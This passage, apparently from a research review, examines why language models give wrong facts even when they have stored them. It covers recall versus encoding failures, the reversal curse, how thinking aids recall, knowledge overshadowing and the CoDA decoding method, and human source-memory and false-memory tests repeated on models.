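| Direct recall | Yes | Yes, without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 56.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 17.9 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9 | 12.2 | 17.6 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6 | 4.0 | 6.8 | 23.1 | 85.2 |
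| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 encoded 98% and 95% of the facts. Without thinking, however, they failed to recall 26% and 34% of all facts despite having encoded them. Thinking recovered more than half of those. Across the models that developers had trained to think, it recovered between 40 and 65%. (Some researchers call errors on stored facts hallucinations despite knowledge, or HK+, and errors from missing knowledge HK−.)

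In Google's Gemma 3 models, encoding failures fell from 85% of facts at 1 billion weights to 23% at 27 billion, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. The larger models had stored many more facts but couldn't reliably produce all of them. If this is right, a developer who wants fewer errors on such facts will gain more from training that helps the model use what it has stored than from a bigger model or more text.

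Switching between the article's wording and everyday wording made no significant difference to the overall success rate in any of 104 comparisons. A new wording may still have helped with some facts and hurt with others, but these results give little reason to expect this kind of rewording to help on average. Providing surrounding text, asking in the other direction or letting the model think did help.

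### Rare facts and reversed questions

Models often get facts about obscure subjects wrong, and failed recall can contribute more to this than missing knowledge, which is researchers' usual explanation. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 63% of the rare and 85% of the popular. Most of this model's difference between rare and popular facts came from recall. For the smaller Gemma models, much more of the difference came from encoding, so an engineer can't predict the type of failure from obscurity alone.

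Reversed questions show a similar pattern. A model may correctly say that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, but fail when asked which famous band played its first gig there. Berglund, Tong and colleagues named this problem in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). They trained models on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", always with the name first. When they gave the description and asked for the name, the correct name was no more likely than a random one, according to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024).

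On WikiProfile the difference was much smaller. GPT-5 directly recalled 83% of its encoded facts when asked direct questions and 74% when asked reversed ones. The disadvantage disappeared with multiple-choice questions, where nine of the 13 models did better on the reversed questions and the other four did about equally well. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have the link in both directions but fail to recall it in one. *Empty shelves or lost keys?* (Calderon and Yona, 2026), Google's summary of the work, calls the reversal curse "a recall problem".

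Multiple choice is weak evidence for that claim, because the options include the name the model has to find. If "Love and Money" is one of them, a model can start from the band and check whether its bassist was Bobby Paterson, which is the direct question again. A model with no link from Paterson to the band could therefore still choose correctly.

Training experiments also suggest that models learn the two directions of a fact separately. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared ordinary next-token training with two methods that hide parts of each sentence and make the model fill them in. Ordinary training left accuracy on reversed facts near zero. The other two methods raised it to between 17% and 100% on three sets of invented facts, but only if training sometimes made the model predict the name that the reversed question asks for; otherwise,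 accuracy was zero. Inside the models, a fact and its reverse appeared to be stored as two separate entries. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports that showing a model both word orders during training largely removed the problem. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, raised a small model's accuracy on reversed facts from near zero to 50% with a different change to the training data.

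These findings are compatible with WikiProfile if training text states many real facts in both orders, but one much more often than the other. The link in the less common direction would then be weak rather than absent. But if a fact appeared in only one order, the model may never have formed the reverse link, in which case the failure is partly one of encoding. More training text in the rarer or missing order would help in both cases, while a hint or a second attempt would help mainly in the first.

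### Why thinking helps

None of these facts needs a chain of reasoning, so it isn't obvious why thinking should help. Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations. Thinking might vary the answers, so that a right one turns up more often, let the model infer the answer from other facts, or help it recall the fact itself. More variety would increase the number of questions with at least one right answer in eight, but not the number with nearly all eight right. The models trained to think improved on both. Thinking also recovered at most about 20% of facts that a model had not encoded. Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence for better recall, though they accept it doesn't rule out inference. For the Gemma models, which were only told to reason step by step, thinking mainly added variety and made right answers less consistent.

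In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced the thinking that Gemini-2.5-Flash had produced with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, and then had the model answer. This filler raised accuracy from 21% to 26% on one set of questions and from 46% to 55% on another. A single "Let me think." helped less, so some of the benefit comes from the extra computation the model does over more tokens. Past about 2,000 tokens of filler, accuracy on one of the sets fell again.

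The content of the thinking also affects whether the model answers correctly. With thinking off, the model wrongly named Jitari Malla as the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues then turned thinking off again and put this list in the question, leaving out the statement that named the tenth king. The model still answered correctly. Across both sets of questions, facts from the model's own thinking helped more than filler of similar length. Gekhman and colleagues compare this to priming in human memory, where thinking of one concept makes related ones easier to retrieve.

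This repair can also introduce errors, because the model has to produce the related facts itself. On the first set, 41% of final answers were right when all the facts in the thinking were correct, compared with 26% when at least one was false. Some of that gap arises because hard questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained between attempts at the same question. Keeping only the attempts with correct facts would have raised accuracy from 28% to 31%, but someone would first have to check those facts, as Gekhman and colleagues did with web search.

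### Words on the tip of the tongue

Calderon and colleagues compare facts that a model has encoded but fails to produce to words on the tip of the tongue. People often recall such a word by thinking of related things or of the occasion when they learned it, and thinking seems to help models in a similar way. Calderon and colleagues also mention the feeling of knowing, in which people expect to recognise an answer that they can't produce. They present both as similarities in function and don't claim that the mechanism is the same.

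The first sound of a word is an especially good cue for people, which suggests testing whether the first token of an answer helps a model. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models the first token of the right answer and had them complete it. This corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors on three sets of English questions, not counting answers only one token long. A random first token lowered accuracy in every model, and a plausible but wrong one lowered it in the models tested with one.

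The correct first token also gives a hint about the answer. Anyone told that the 1900 Olympics took place in a city starting with "P" may guess Paris. Sok and colleagues therefore compared the correct first token with a wrong one that suited the same type of question and to which the model had assigned about the same probability. Four models continued more confidently from the correct token in 60 to 67% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. This is evidence that the models had some information about the answer beyond the hint, but the effect is modest. The share of errors that the hint corrects therefore probably overstates the share that are retrieval failures.

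The cue can't be used directly to repair errors, because it requires the answer. Without it, the models rarely found the right start, since they were usually more confident in a wrong one. People with a word on the tip of the tongue keep searching for it, whereas a model commits to a wrong answer. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) found that as models grew, more of their wrong answers came when they had also given the right one a substantial probability.

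### How many of these facts are really stored?

Calderon and colleagues' definitions make recall failures easy to find. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two priming tasks, but it counts as known only if the model also answers all four other questions correctly. They chose this rule because one success is enough to show that something is stored, while real knowledge should survive a change of wording or direction. But the rule alone can make facts look lost. Suppose a model passes each of the six tests with probability 0.9, independently of the others, so that reading the article doesn't help. It will pass at least one priming task for 1 − 0.1² = 99% of facts and all four other questions for 0.9⁴ = 66%. About a third of the facts will look stored but inaccessible, as they did for GPT-5.

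Answers about the same fact aren't independent, and the published figures allow a better estimate. Without thinking, GPT-5 failed at least one direct question on 17% of the facts it encoded, at least one reverse question on 26%, and at least one of the four questions on 35%. So it failed in both directions on only about 8% of the facts (17 + 26 − 35), and in just one direction on more than a quarter. Someone who asks GPT-5 a single question will therefore see fewer recall failures than "a third of facts" suggests. A model that reliably answers in one direction clearly has the fact in some form, so for those facts the evidence of storage doesn't depend on the priming tasks.

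For the rest it does, and a hundred words about Glasgow musicians may let a model infer a name it never connected with the band. Calderon and colleagues reduced this risk by removing guessable answers and not letting the models think. The text didn't give the answers away to every model, since Gemma 3 1B passed a priming task for only 14% of facts. But a larger model has learned more about the other people in the paragraph and could guess better. Facts from after a model's training would be a good control, because any success on them would have to come from the text.

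Facts from Wikipedia are also more likely to have been stored, because developers probably give it particular weight in training. Much of what people ask about is less well covered. When Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, had GPT-5-mini write encyclopedia articles from memory, 74.7% of its statements on subjects with a Wikipedia page were verifiably true, and the share was lower for subjects without one. *Blind Men and the Elephant* asked 32 models about topics, taken from little-read web pages, on which sources give two different accounts. The best model gave both accounts for only 52% of the questions. Neither test separates missing knowledge from retrieval failure, but both make it risky to apply the 95 to 98% figure to facts in general. That figure also comes from models that their developers have since replaced, and most of the later studies used smaller open models and other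 tests.

A model that recognises an answer but can't produce it may instead have learned the fact only partly. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as that the drug Hoibalbali cures the disease Blue Striped Axzazari. The models first learned to confirm or reject a proposed cure well above chance, while still almost never being able to name the cure. With enough further training, the gap usually closed. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 showed the same order on real facts. As coverage of the facts increased from lottery numbers to basketball scores and share prices, they went from failing at both tasks, to only recognising the answer, to doing both.

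On this view, many of the "lost keys" are facts the model stored only weakly, and more training on them would help after all. The same experiment also gives a reason to distrust recognition as a sign of knowledge. After Davidson and colleagues retrained the models on a new answer, the models stopped producing the old one but still accepted both as correct.

Failures that appear after further training are better evidence of retrieval problems, because the model could once produce the facts. Davidson and colleagues found that further training on unrelated facts sharply reduced models' ability to produce what they had learned, while their ability to recognise it declined more slowly. In *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), training a model on a specialist subject cut its score on open trivia questions from 65% to 44%, but its scores on two multiple-choice tests stayed about the same or rose slightly.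 The multiple-choice tests covered different facts, so this comparison doesn't show that the model still recognised the trivia answers it no longer gave.

Answers alone can't show what went wrong inside the model. *From Storage to Access* (2026) points out that when models work in free text, researchers can only infer from changes in the output that some stored fact has become active. A failure at any of the three steps in recalling a fact could produce the same grades.

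The profiles also don't record what the wrong answer was. In one version of the test about the king of Nepal, filler replaced the helpful facts, and the model named the seventh king instead of the tenth. This looks like a retrieval failure, since the model could produce the right name under other conditions. It is also a conflation, because the model gave another king's name. The same error can fit both categories because retrieval failure describes whether the model had the fact, while conflation describes where its answer came from.

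## Training experiments that produce conflation

When a model names the seventh king of Nepal instead of the tenth, outsiders can't check how often its training text mentioned either king. Researchers studying what causes conflations therefore use models whose training text they can search, or train models on text they wrote themselves.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, asked OLMo-7B, an open model with published training text, questions with two conditions. When they asked for outstanding female AI scientists, the model named Fei-Fei Li but also two men, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. They counted 431 mentions of male AI scientists in the training text and none of female ones, though the count probably missed some mentions of women, since the model named Li. When they asked who was *not* a theoretical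 physicist known for the theory of relativity, the model answered Albert Einstein.

They call this knowledge overshadowing. If *A* is the condition "AI scientist", *B* is the condition "female" and *y* is an answer, then

*p*(*y* | *A*, *B*) ≈ *p*(*y* | *A*)

The model answers much as it would if the question left out the word "female". The names it gives belong to the more common group, so the error is a conflation.

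### The law of knowledge overshadowing

The same group turned this observation into a formula. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, consider *m* training statements about a popular item and *n* about a rarer one. All of them share some tokens. Each also has tokens of its own, and the two items have different answers. Overshadowing occurs when the model reads the rarer item's tokens and returns the popular item's answer. Three quantities describe the situation:

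- Relative popularity is *P* = *m*/*n*.
- Relative length is *L* = (shared tokens + distinguishing tokens) / distinguishing tokens. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", which one model completed with "Kim Jong Un", only "singer" distinguishes the question from others about famous North Koreans. The other six words are shared, so *L* = (6 + 1)/1 = 7.
- The relative error rate *R* is the rate at which the model gives the popular answer to the rarer question, divided by the rate at which it gives that answer to the popular question, where it is correct. A model that answers "Dubai" to 90% of the questions where Dubai is right and to 45% of those where Istanbul is right has *R* = 0.45/0.90 = 0.5.

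Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on statements made of random tokens, so that no outside knowledge could interfere and none of the statements contradicted another. They varied popularity from 2:1 to 100:1, relative length from 1:1 to 100:1, and model size from 160 million weights upwards, changing one at a time. The error rate rose in a straight line with the logarithm of each:

*R* = α log(*P*/*P*ᶜ),  *R* = β log(*L*/*L*ᶜ),  *R* = γ log(*S*/*S*ᶜ)

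Here *S* is the number of weights, and the other symbols are constants that the researchers fit to the data. Each doubling of *P* should therefore add the same number of percentage points.

This can be checked against the group's 2024 experiments, which fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a Meta model, on invented events and their locations. The error rate was 51.2% at 10:1 and 74.4% at 100:1, so a tenfold increase in popularity added 23.2 points. On a logarithmic scale, a straight line between these two rates predicts 51.2 + 23.2 × log₁₀(2.5) = 60.4% at 25:1 and 67.4% at 50:1. The measured rates were within about one point of these, at 59.4% and 67.8%. The same calculation overestimates the rates for another model, GPT-J-6B, predicting 47.6% and 61.8% when the measured rates were 40.2% and 52.4%. The line must also fail at high ratios, since it would put Llama-2-7B's error rate above 100% beyond about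 1,300:1.

Zhang and colleagues tested the law more thoroughly by fitting it to the random-token models and then predicting the error rates of models fine-tuned on ordinary sentences about times, places, gender, negation and logic. The predictions were off by 8.0% of the measured rate on average, so a typical prediction for a true rate of 50% would be 46% or 54%. The largest of these models had 13 billion weights, and there are only single examples for much larger ones. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly said a dead cat in Schrödinger's box had no chance of being alive, but said 50% when the word "dead" appeared within a longer description of the box.

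The effect of size is less regular than the formula implies. In the 2024 experiments, the error rate on random tokens at 10:1 was 47% for a Pythia model with 160 million weights, 39% for one with 1 billion and 63% for one with 2.8 billion. The 7-billion-weight models had the highest averages, but they also came from other developers.

Zhang and colleagues argue that better models make more of these errors because they over-generalise, learning the popular pattern so well that they apply it where they shouldn't. They derive an upper bound on the model's error on new popular statements, and the bound falls as *m* and *L* increase. This bound doesn't prove anything about rarer statements. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues found better evidence by increasing weight decay, a standard way to make a network generalise better. The overshadowing errors increased too.

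Some of the training data allow a simpler explanation. In the location task at 5:1, five unrelated events have the answer "Dubai" and one has "Istanbul", and they share only the wording of the question. The places are arbitrary. For example, one event in the Dubai group is a musician's move to Paris. A model that had learned none of the events would do best to answer "Dubai" every time, and its *R* would be 1. This would be a guess from the base rate, but under the law it counts the same as a confusion between two things the model knows.

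### Subtracting the popular answer

If a neglected word causes the error, then making the model attend more to that word should correct it. Zhang and colleagues do this with a method called CoDA, which changes only how software picks each token, not the model's weights. In their example, the model Qwen was asked about a famous African researcher in machine learning and answered Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian.

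1. Mask one word of the question at a time and run the model on each version. One version lacks "African".
2. Compare the probabilities of the likely next tokens with and without the word. If they are much the same, the word is overshadowed. Only tokens with at least 1% of the top token's probability count as likely.
3. Give each likely token *y* the score log *p*(*y* | full question) − log *p*(*y* | masked question). A token that is likely only with the full question has no suitable second term, so the method substitutes a low probability from among the other tokens, which gives it a high score.
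4. Choose the token with the highest score.

Suppose the full question gives Bengio a probability of 0.40 and Moustapha Cissé, who is Senegalese, 0.10, while the masked question gives them 0.50 and 0.02. Bengio scores log(0.40/0.50) = −0.22 and Cissé scores log(0.10/0.02) = 1.61, so the answer changes to Cissé. (These probabilities are invented.)

The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers when the software always picks the most probable token, and then with CoDA:

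| Test | What the model has to do | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MemoTrap, proverbs | End a famous proverb with a different word | 28.8 → 41.9 | 31.3 → 42.5 |
| MemoTrap, translation | Translate proverbs with changed endings | 47.5 → 56.2 | 49.4 → 58.6 |
| MemoTrap, hate speech | Avoid completing hateful text | 9.0 → 16.0 | 14.0 → 22.0 |
| MemoTrap, science | Answer questions on the history of science | 33.4 → 38.9 | 36.7 → 43.7 |
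| NQ-Swap | Use a name in a document that conflicts with what the model learned | 8.5 → 26.8 | 12.6 → 27.7 |
| Overshadow, times | Give the date of a rarer invented event | 41.4 → 65.0 | 39.5 → 61.2 |
| Overshadow, random tokens | Give the rarer answer | 20.8 → 46.8 | 21.6 → 49.5 |

CoDA produced its largest gains on the group's own overshadowing tests. On five general tests, including trivia, Llama-2-7B's scores rose or fell by about two points or less. CoDA's effect is therefore fairly specific, but not limited to conflation, since MemoTrap and NQ-Swap mostly test whether a model follows its context instead of repeating what it memorized. Even with CoDA, Llama-2-7B got more than half of the random-token questions wrong.

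Simpler fixes did much worse. Choosing the most consistent of several answers slightly lowered both models' scores on the invented events, as expected if the models keep repeating the same wrong answer. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues had also tried repeating the neglected condition in the question, which sometimes lowered the error rate and sometimes raised it.

### Similar names and related answers

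Zhang and colleagues varied how often each item appeared in training, while Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, varied how much the items resembled each other. They trained Qwen 2.5-1.5B, a small open model, to name the countries of up to a million invented places, then tested whether it could still name the countries of real ones. Some invented places had names built from pieces of real names, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random labels such as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

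The model learned both kinds perfectly. A million name-like places cost it 39 percentage points of accuracy on facts it had known, while a million random labels cost at most 4. If the model had simply run out of room, both kinds should have done similar damage. In a smaller experiment with 10,000 new places, Kaplan and colleagues replaced one or two pieces of each name with random characters. The more the model's internal vectors for the new places resembled those for real cities, the more it forgot:

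| Names of the new places | Similarity to real cities before training | Accuracy lost (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random labels | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Recombined real names | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Their explanation treats the weights as a memory in which each subject has a key (its internal vector) and each answer has a score. When the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, the score of "Greece" also rises for every other subject, in proportion to the overlap between that subject's key and Bergadena's. The model forgets that Milan is in Italy when "Greece" scores higher than "Italy" for Milan. The measured drop in accuracy fits this account, but doesn't by itself show that the wrong answers were the countries of subjects with overlapping keys. Kaplan and colleagues prevented most of the drop by penalising the model during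 training for departing from the output probabilities of an earlier copy of itself. This reduced the drop in accuracy on a set of real facts from about 15 points to 2.

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) suggests how such training could make a model overlook the distinguishing word. Learning unknown facts reduced the model's attention to the key name in a question, and adding a few known facts late in training restored it. The errors spread to other tasks according to similarity in wording, not meaning.

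Resemblance also causes errors in human memory, for example when two sources are similar. In the fan effect, people retrieve a fact more slowly the more other facts they have learned about the same thing. The closest match for overshadowing is Reason's absent-minded slips, in which a frequent action replaces a rarer one that starts the same way. The Welsh bus driver's trip under the low bridge differed from his usual one only in the height of the bus, so in the law's terms both *P* and *L* were high. But none of these training experiments tested people, so they support a similarity in the pattern of errors, not in its cause.

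An irrelevant sentence in the context can also lead a model to the wrong answer. In *Stochastic Chameleons*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) placed such sentences before factual questions. Llama-3-8B gave French as the original language of the film *A Secret*, but changed its answer to Japanese after reading that Honda makes the Honda Civic. The answer was still in the class the question called for, a language, but the irrelevant sentence influenced which language the model chose. Cheng and colleagues examined 500 candidate answers that became likely only after an irrelevant sentence was added. Of these, 84% belonged to the right class, 82% drew on the added sentence and 71% did both.

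Most of this effect doesn't show up in accuracy. The added sentences lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy only from 47% to 43% but changed 38% of its answers, many of which were wrong to begin with. The model seemed to compute both candidate answers and output the stronger one. When Cheng and colleagues blocked attention to the irrelevant sentence in two layers, 465 of 1,000 answers switched from the sentence's candidate to one based on the question. The added sentence provided the top answer in about 25% of cases with 8 billion weights and 24% with 70 billion, so this kind of conflation doesn't follow the rule that larger models do worse.

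### Conflation in frontier models

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested some of the leading models of early 2026, which their developers have since replaced. Each of 2,925 questions named two similar scientists and gave a description that fitted both, plus one fact that ruled out one of them. A simplified version would describe a great physicist who did *not* formulate special relativity and offer Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein. The models had no web search. Hu and colleagues also asked about the decisive fact separately for each scientist:

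| Model | Thinking | Wrong scientist chosen | Errors despite knowing both facts | Errors with both profiles supplied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Low | 23.9% | 61% of errors | 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | High | 6.2% | 36% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Off | 37.2% | 55% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | On | 10.6% | 45% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | Low | 11.8% | 58% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 10.3% | 53% | 0% |
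| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low | 2.5% | 78% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | 3.2% | 80% | 0% |

Gemini helped to write the questions, which may have given it an advantage. In every row, a large share of the cases where the model chose the wrong scientist involved facts that it gave correctly when asked about one scientist at a time. Supplying both profiles removed nearly all the errors, so the models could usually make the comparison when given the facts.

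All the models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, which doesn't fit a simple preference for famous names. GPT-5.2 with high thinking, for example, was wrong 8.2% of the time in those cases and 13.5% in the others. This doesn't refute the law, because *P* compares statements that share particular words, not the overall fame of two people. "Chicago" can overshadow "Honolulu" however famous Obama is, and Cheang and colleagues found that errors of association arise mainly with popular subjects. But Hu and colleagues couldn't count the relevant statements in the models' secret training text, so their results don't confirm the law either.

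*When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) suggests that confusion over similar names may be mainly a problem for smaller models. Models judged whether two historical records about people from the Mongol Empire described the same person. Qwen3-8B made 13 errors when it saw the names, all of them merging two different people. It had kept ten of these pairs apart when the names were hidden. Its overall accuracy fell from 94% with the names hidden to 88% with them shown, but this drop could still be due to chance. Four commercial systems made almost no errors.

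Small training runs therefore can't be used to estimate how often deployed models conflate things. In real text the same fact appears in many wordings, and Zhang and colleagues accept that nobody can yet count them accurately enough to calculate *P*. Their comparison of model sizes also held the training data fixed, whereas developers usually train larger models on more text, which may include more statements about the rarer item. Post-training adds abstention and thinking, and the table above shows that thinking alone can remove most of a model's conflations or hardly any. The small runs do establish that a model can conflate two things after training only on consistent statements, so removing false statements from the training text would not be enough to prevent conflation.

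### Is a conflation a retrieval failure?

Many of the errors Hu and colleagues found meet the definition of a retrieval failure, because the model gave the facts in reply to one prompt but didn't use them in reply to another, where it named a competing scientist instead. The errors in the overshadowing experiments are harder to classify. The rarer statement was in the training data, but the model may never have stored it, in which case the popular answer filled a gap. CoDA recovered some of the rarer answers without further training, which suggests that the model had stored them. But subtracting the popular answer also makes every other answer more likely, including lucky guesses.

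The rank of the right answer gives some indication of whether a model had stored the fact. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined errors that models had made with at least 95% confidence. For well-known facts, the first token of the right answer was among the model's five most probable tokens in more than half the cases, as we would expect if a wrong answer had narrowly outranked it. For obscure facts, it typically ranked between 16th and 42nd, and in over a third of cases it wasn't in the top 100, which looks more like the fact was missing from the model. A high rank doesn't prove that the model had stored the fact, though, because a model that has learned only that the answer is a city will rank many cities highly.

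Removing the competitor's advantage is a stronger test. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on two groups of invented people, with each group's home towns, employers and other details drawn from a separate list. They then trained it only on new people with details from the second list. The model soon stopped giving the right answers for the first group. It partly recovered them as training continued, although it never saw those people again, and then slowly lost them for good.

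The early collapse came from a shift, common to all the old facts, towards answers from the second list. When Palit and colleagues subtracted this shift, the model recalled the first group almost perfectly, so it had not lost those facts. The slow loss remained because it came from separate changes to each fact. In OLMo 2 1B, a model trained on real text, removing one direction from each change to the weights similarly restored most of the old facts. Palit and colleagues compare this to a 1960s finding in psychology that suppressed associations return once the interference stops.

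A similar experiment could settle whether overshadowing is a failure of retrieval or of storage. Researchers would train one model on both the popular and the rarer statements and a second model on the popular ones alone, then remove the popular answer's advantage in both. If the right answer then appeared only in the first model, the conflation was a retrieval failure caused by competition from the popular answer. If it appeared in neither, or equally often in both, the first model had probably never stored the rarer fact. Conflation would need a separate explanation if models that had seen two similar items equally often still mistook each for the other, because neither item would have an advantage to remove. Kaplan and colleagues found that the damage grew with similarity even when the number of new facts stayed the same, which makes this plausible, but they didn't test whether the confusion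 runs both ways.

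## Human memory experiments repeated on models

Psychologists usually use lists of words or simple invented facts to study how people mix up similar memories, and researchers can give the same material to a language model. In most of these experiments, the model reads the material in the conversation and then answers questions about it. The results therefore mainly concern the model's memory for its context, whereas an error about Obama's birthplace concerns knowledge stored in its weights.

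### Who wrote the word?

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (July 2026) applies a reality monitoring test designed for people to six open models from the Gemma 3 and Llama families. In each trial, the model either gets a pair of related words and copies the second, or gets only the first word and comes up with a related one. It then says whether it was given the second word or generated it, and rates its confidence from 1 to 6.

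In the first experiment, each model judged whether it had produced a word or been given it, either in the same reply or a couple of turns later. All six models identified their own words perfectly, since they could still read the blank they had filled. Most also tended to answer "own". In the version with several turns, Gemma 3 12B claimed about half of the supplied words as its own, so its perfect score on its own words is little evidence that it could tell the two apart.

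Most errors on supplied words began when the model miscopied a word. The researchers call this a "reading hallucination", whether or not the model shows any doubt. For example, a model might receive "bed" and "pillow" but write "blanket" as the second word, then say it came up with that word itself. The test counts this as a source error, even though the model did come up with "blanket". Gemma 3 12B miscopied 63% of the supplied words when it did everything in one reply, but it named the right source for all 53 words it copied correctly.

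Even for this model, copying errors don't explain all the wrong judgments. In the version with several turns, it miscopied only 10% of the words, but of the 129 it copied correctly, it judged only 69 correctly, which is close to guessing. The 91% estimate for this model's correctly copied words hides this result because it came from a statistical analysis of both versions together.

The second experiment was closer to a human memory test. The model first worked through 10 or 20 pairs, half of them with a supplied second word. Only then did the source questions begin, and they showed only the first word of each pair. In half of the runs the model also received feedback on its previous answer at every step. The table shows the percentage of correct judgements, of which there were 72,000 in all:

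| | Supplied words | Own words | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without feedback | 76.3 | 38.5 | 57.4 |
| With feedback | 56.5 | 56.7 | 56.6 |
| All runs | 66.4 | 47.6 | 57.0 |

Guessing would give an average of 50%. The higher score for supplied words looks like better memory for them, but a model that always answered "supplied" would get 100% of the supplied words and none of its own. Psychologists separate memory from such a habit with a measure called *d′*:

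*d′* = *z*(share of own words called "own") − *z*(share of supplied words called "own")

Here *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations. If a model answers "own" equally often for both kinds of word, *d′* is zero, however often that is. Without feedback, *d′* was close to zero for most models. One version of Gemma 3 27B got every one of its own words wrong in 376 of 400 runs. Only Llama 3.3 70B could clearly tell the sources apart, with a *d′* of 2.0 after 10 pairs and 1.6 after 20. A *d′* of 2 corresponds to about 84% correct for a model that favors neither answer. The larger Llama 4 did no better than the small models on several measures.

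The researchers interpret the advantage for supplied words as support for the source monitoring framework, in which memories from external sources contain more perceptual and contextual detail. But because *d′* is near zero, a bias toward answering "supplied" is a simpler explanation.

Copying errors can't explain these failures, because the words the models mostly got wrong were their own, which they don't copy. Without feedback, the models were right on 79% of the supplied words they had copied correctly and 68% of those they hadn't, a much smaller difference than in the first experiment. With feedback, they did slightly worse on the correctly copied words.

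All the pairs were still in the conversation, so a model could in principle have looked back to see whether the second word had been blank. The required reply allowed only a judgement and a confidence rating, so the model couldn't write out the pair first. The researchers also left the limit on context length at the software's default, so if a conversation outgrew it, the model could no longer read the earliest pairs. That limit probably isn't the main cause of the poor results, because without feedback the models did almost as badly with 10 pairs as with 20.

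Feedback on whether answers were right, without explanations, removed the difference between words supplied to the models and words they produced themselves, but did not change the average. It also raised the odds of a copying error almost fourfold. Llama 3.3 70B improved slightly with 10 pairs. Gemma 3 12B fell well below chance (*d′* = −0.95), which means it often had the right information but swapped the two answers.

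In the first experiment, the models were more confident when they were right. In the second, confidence did not help identify errors, because average confidence in right and wrong answers differed by only 0.001 points on the six-point scale. Without feedback, the models were very slightly more confident in their right answers, but this was cancelled out by an equal difference in favor of wrong answers when they received feedback. Confidence varied far more between models than between right and wrong answers.

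Llama 3.3 70B was most accurate with feedback and 10 pairs, but in that condition a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one only about a third of the time. This was partly because the model's confidence differed between the two kinds of word. Among supplied words alone, feedback made its confidence a better guide to which answers were right.

### The human bias

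People make a similar error. Garrison, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Monitoring what is real*, tested 45 volunteers with familiar pairs such as "Laurel and Hardy". The volunteers either saw or heard both names, or completed the pair themselves. Later, they were given only the first name and had to say which they had done. They recognised 90% of the pairs they had completed and 83% of those they had been given. But when they made an error, they were more likely to mistake their own words for presented ones than the reverse.

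One explanation is the "it had to be you" effect, in which people expect to remember the effort of making something up, so they assume that a memory with no trace of effort came from outside. The models in the delayed test also leaned towards answering "supplied". However, most models in the immediate test leaned the other way, and people in such studies distinguish the sources far better than chance. The bias that models share with people in one of the two experiments is therefore weak evidence that it has the same cause in both.

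Similarity also affects people and the models differently. Closely related words make source errors more likely in people, but in the models related pairs led to slightly fewer copying errors and had almost no effect on judgements of source. A conversation with a chatbot does resemble one situation in which people find it hard to remember sources. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) describes an experiment by Landau and Marsh in which people alternated between solving word puzzles and copying sentences from the experimenter, and later got the source of much of the material wrong.

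### The list without "sleep"

The list that makes people remember "needle" is a DRM list, named after James Deese, Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott. Another DRM list contains "bed", "tired" and "dream" but not "sleep". The missing word is called the critical lure, and in studies people say it was on the list about 55 to 70% of the time.

Two studies appear to disagree about whether language models falsely remember words as people do. *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (De Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) concludes that larger models are not susceptible to this error, while *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (Cao, Schooler and Zafarani, 2025) concludes that models make it much as people do.

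| | De Langis and colleagues | Cao and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models | Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2, in a small and a large version each | GPT-4.1, with Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B for comparison |
| Lists | 12, all in the first message | 8, with 15 words each |
| Test | 168 questions, one per message | 48 words, including 8 lures for the studied lists |
| Wording of the prompt | 30 variants | 1 |
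| Lures accepted | Large versions: 0 to 1.1%; small versions: 6.8%, 20.2% and 31.7% | GPT-4.1: 11.4%; the other two: none |
| Other unseen words accepted | None, except 32.8% for Qwen2 7B | GPT-4.1: 5.3% |

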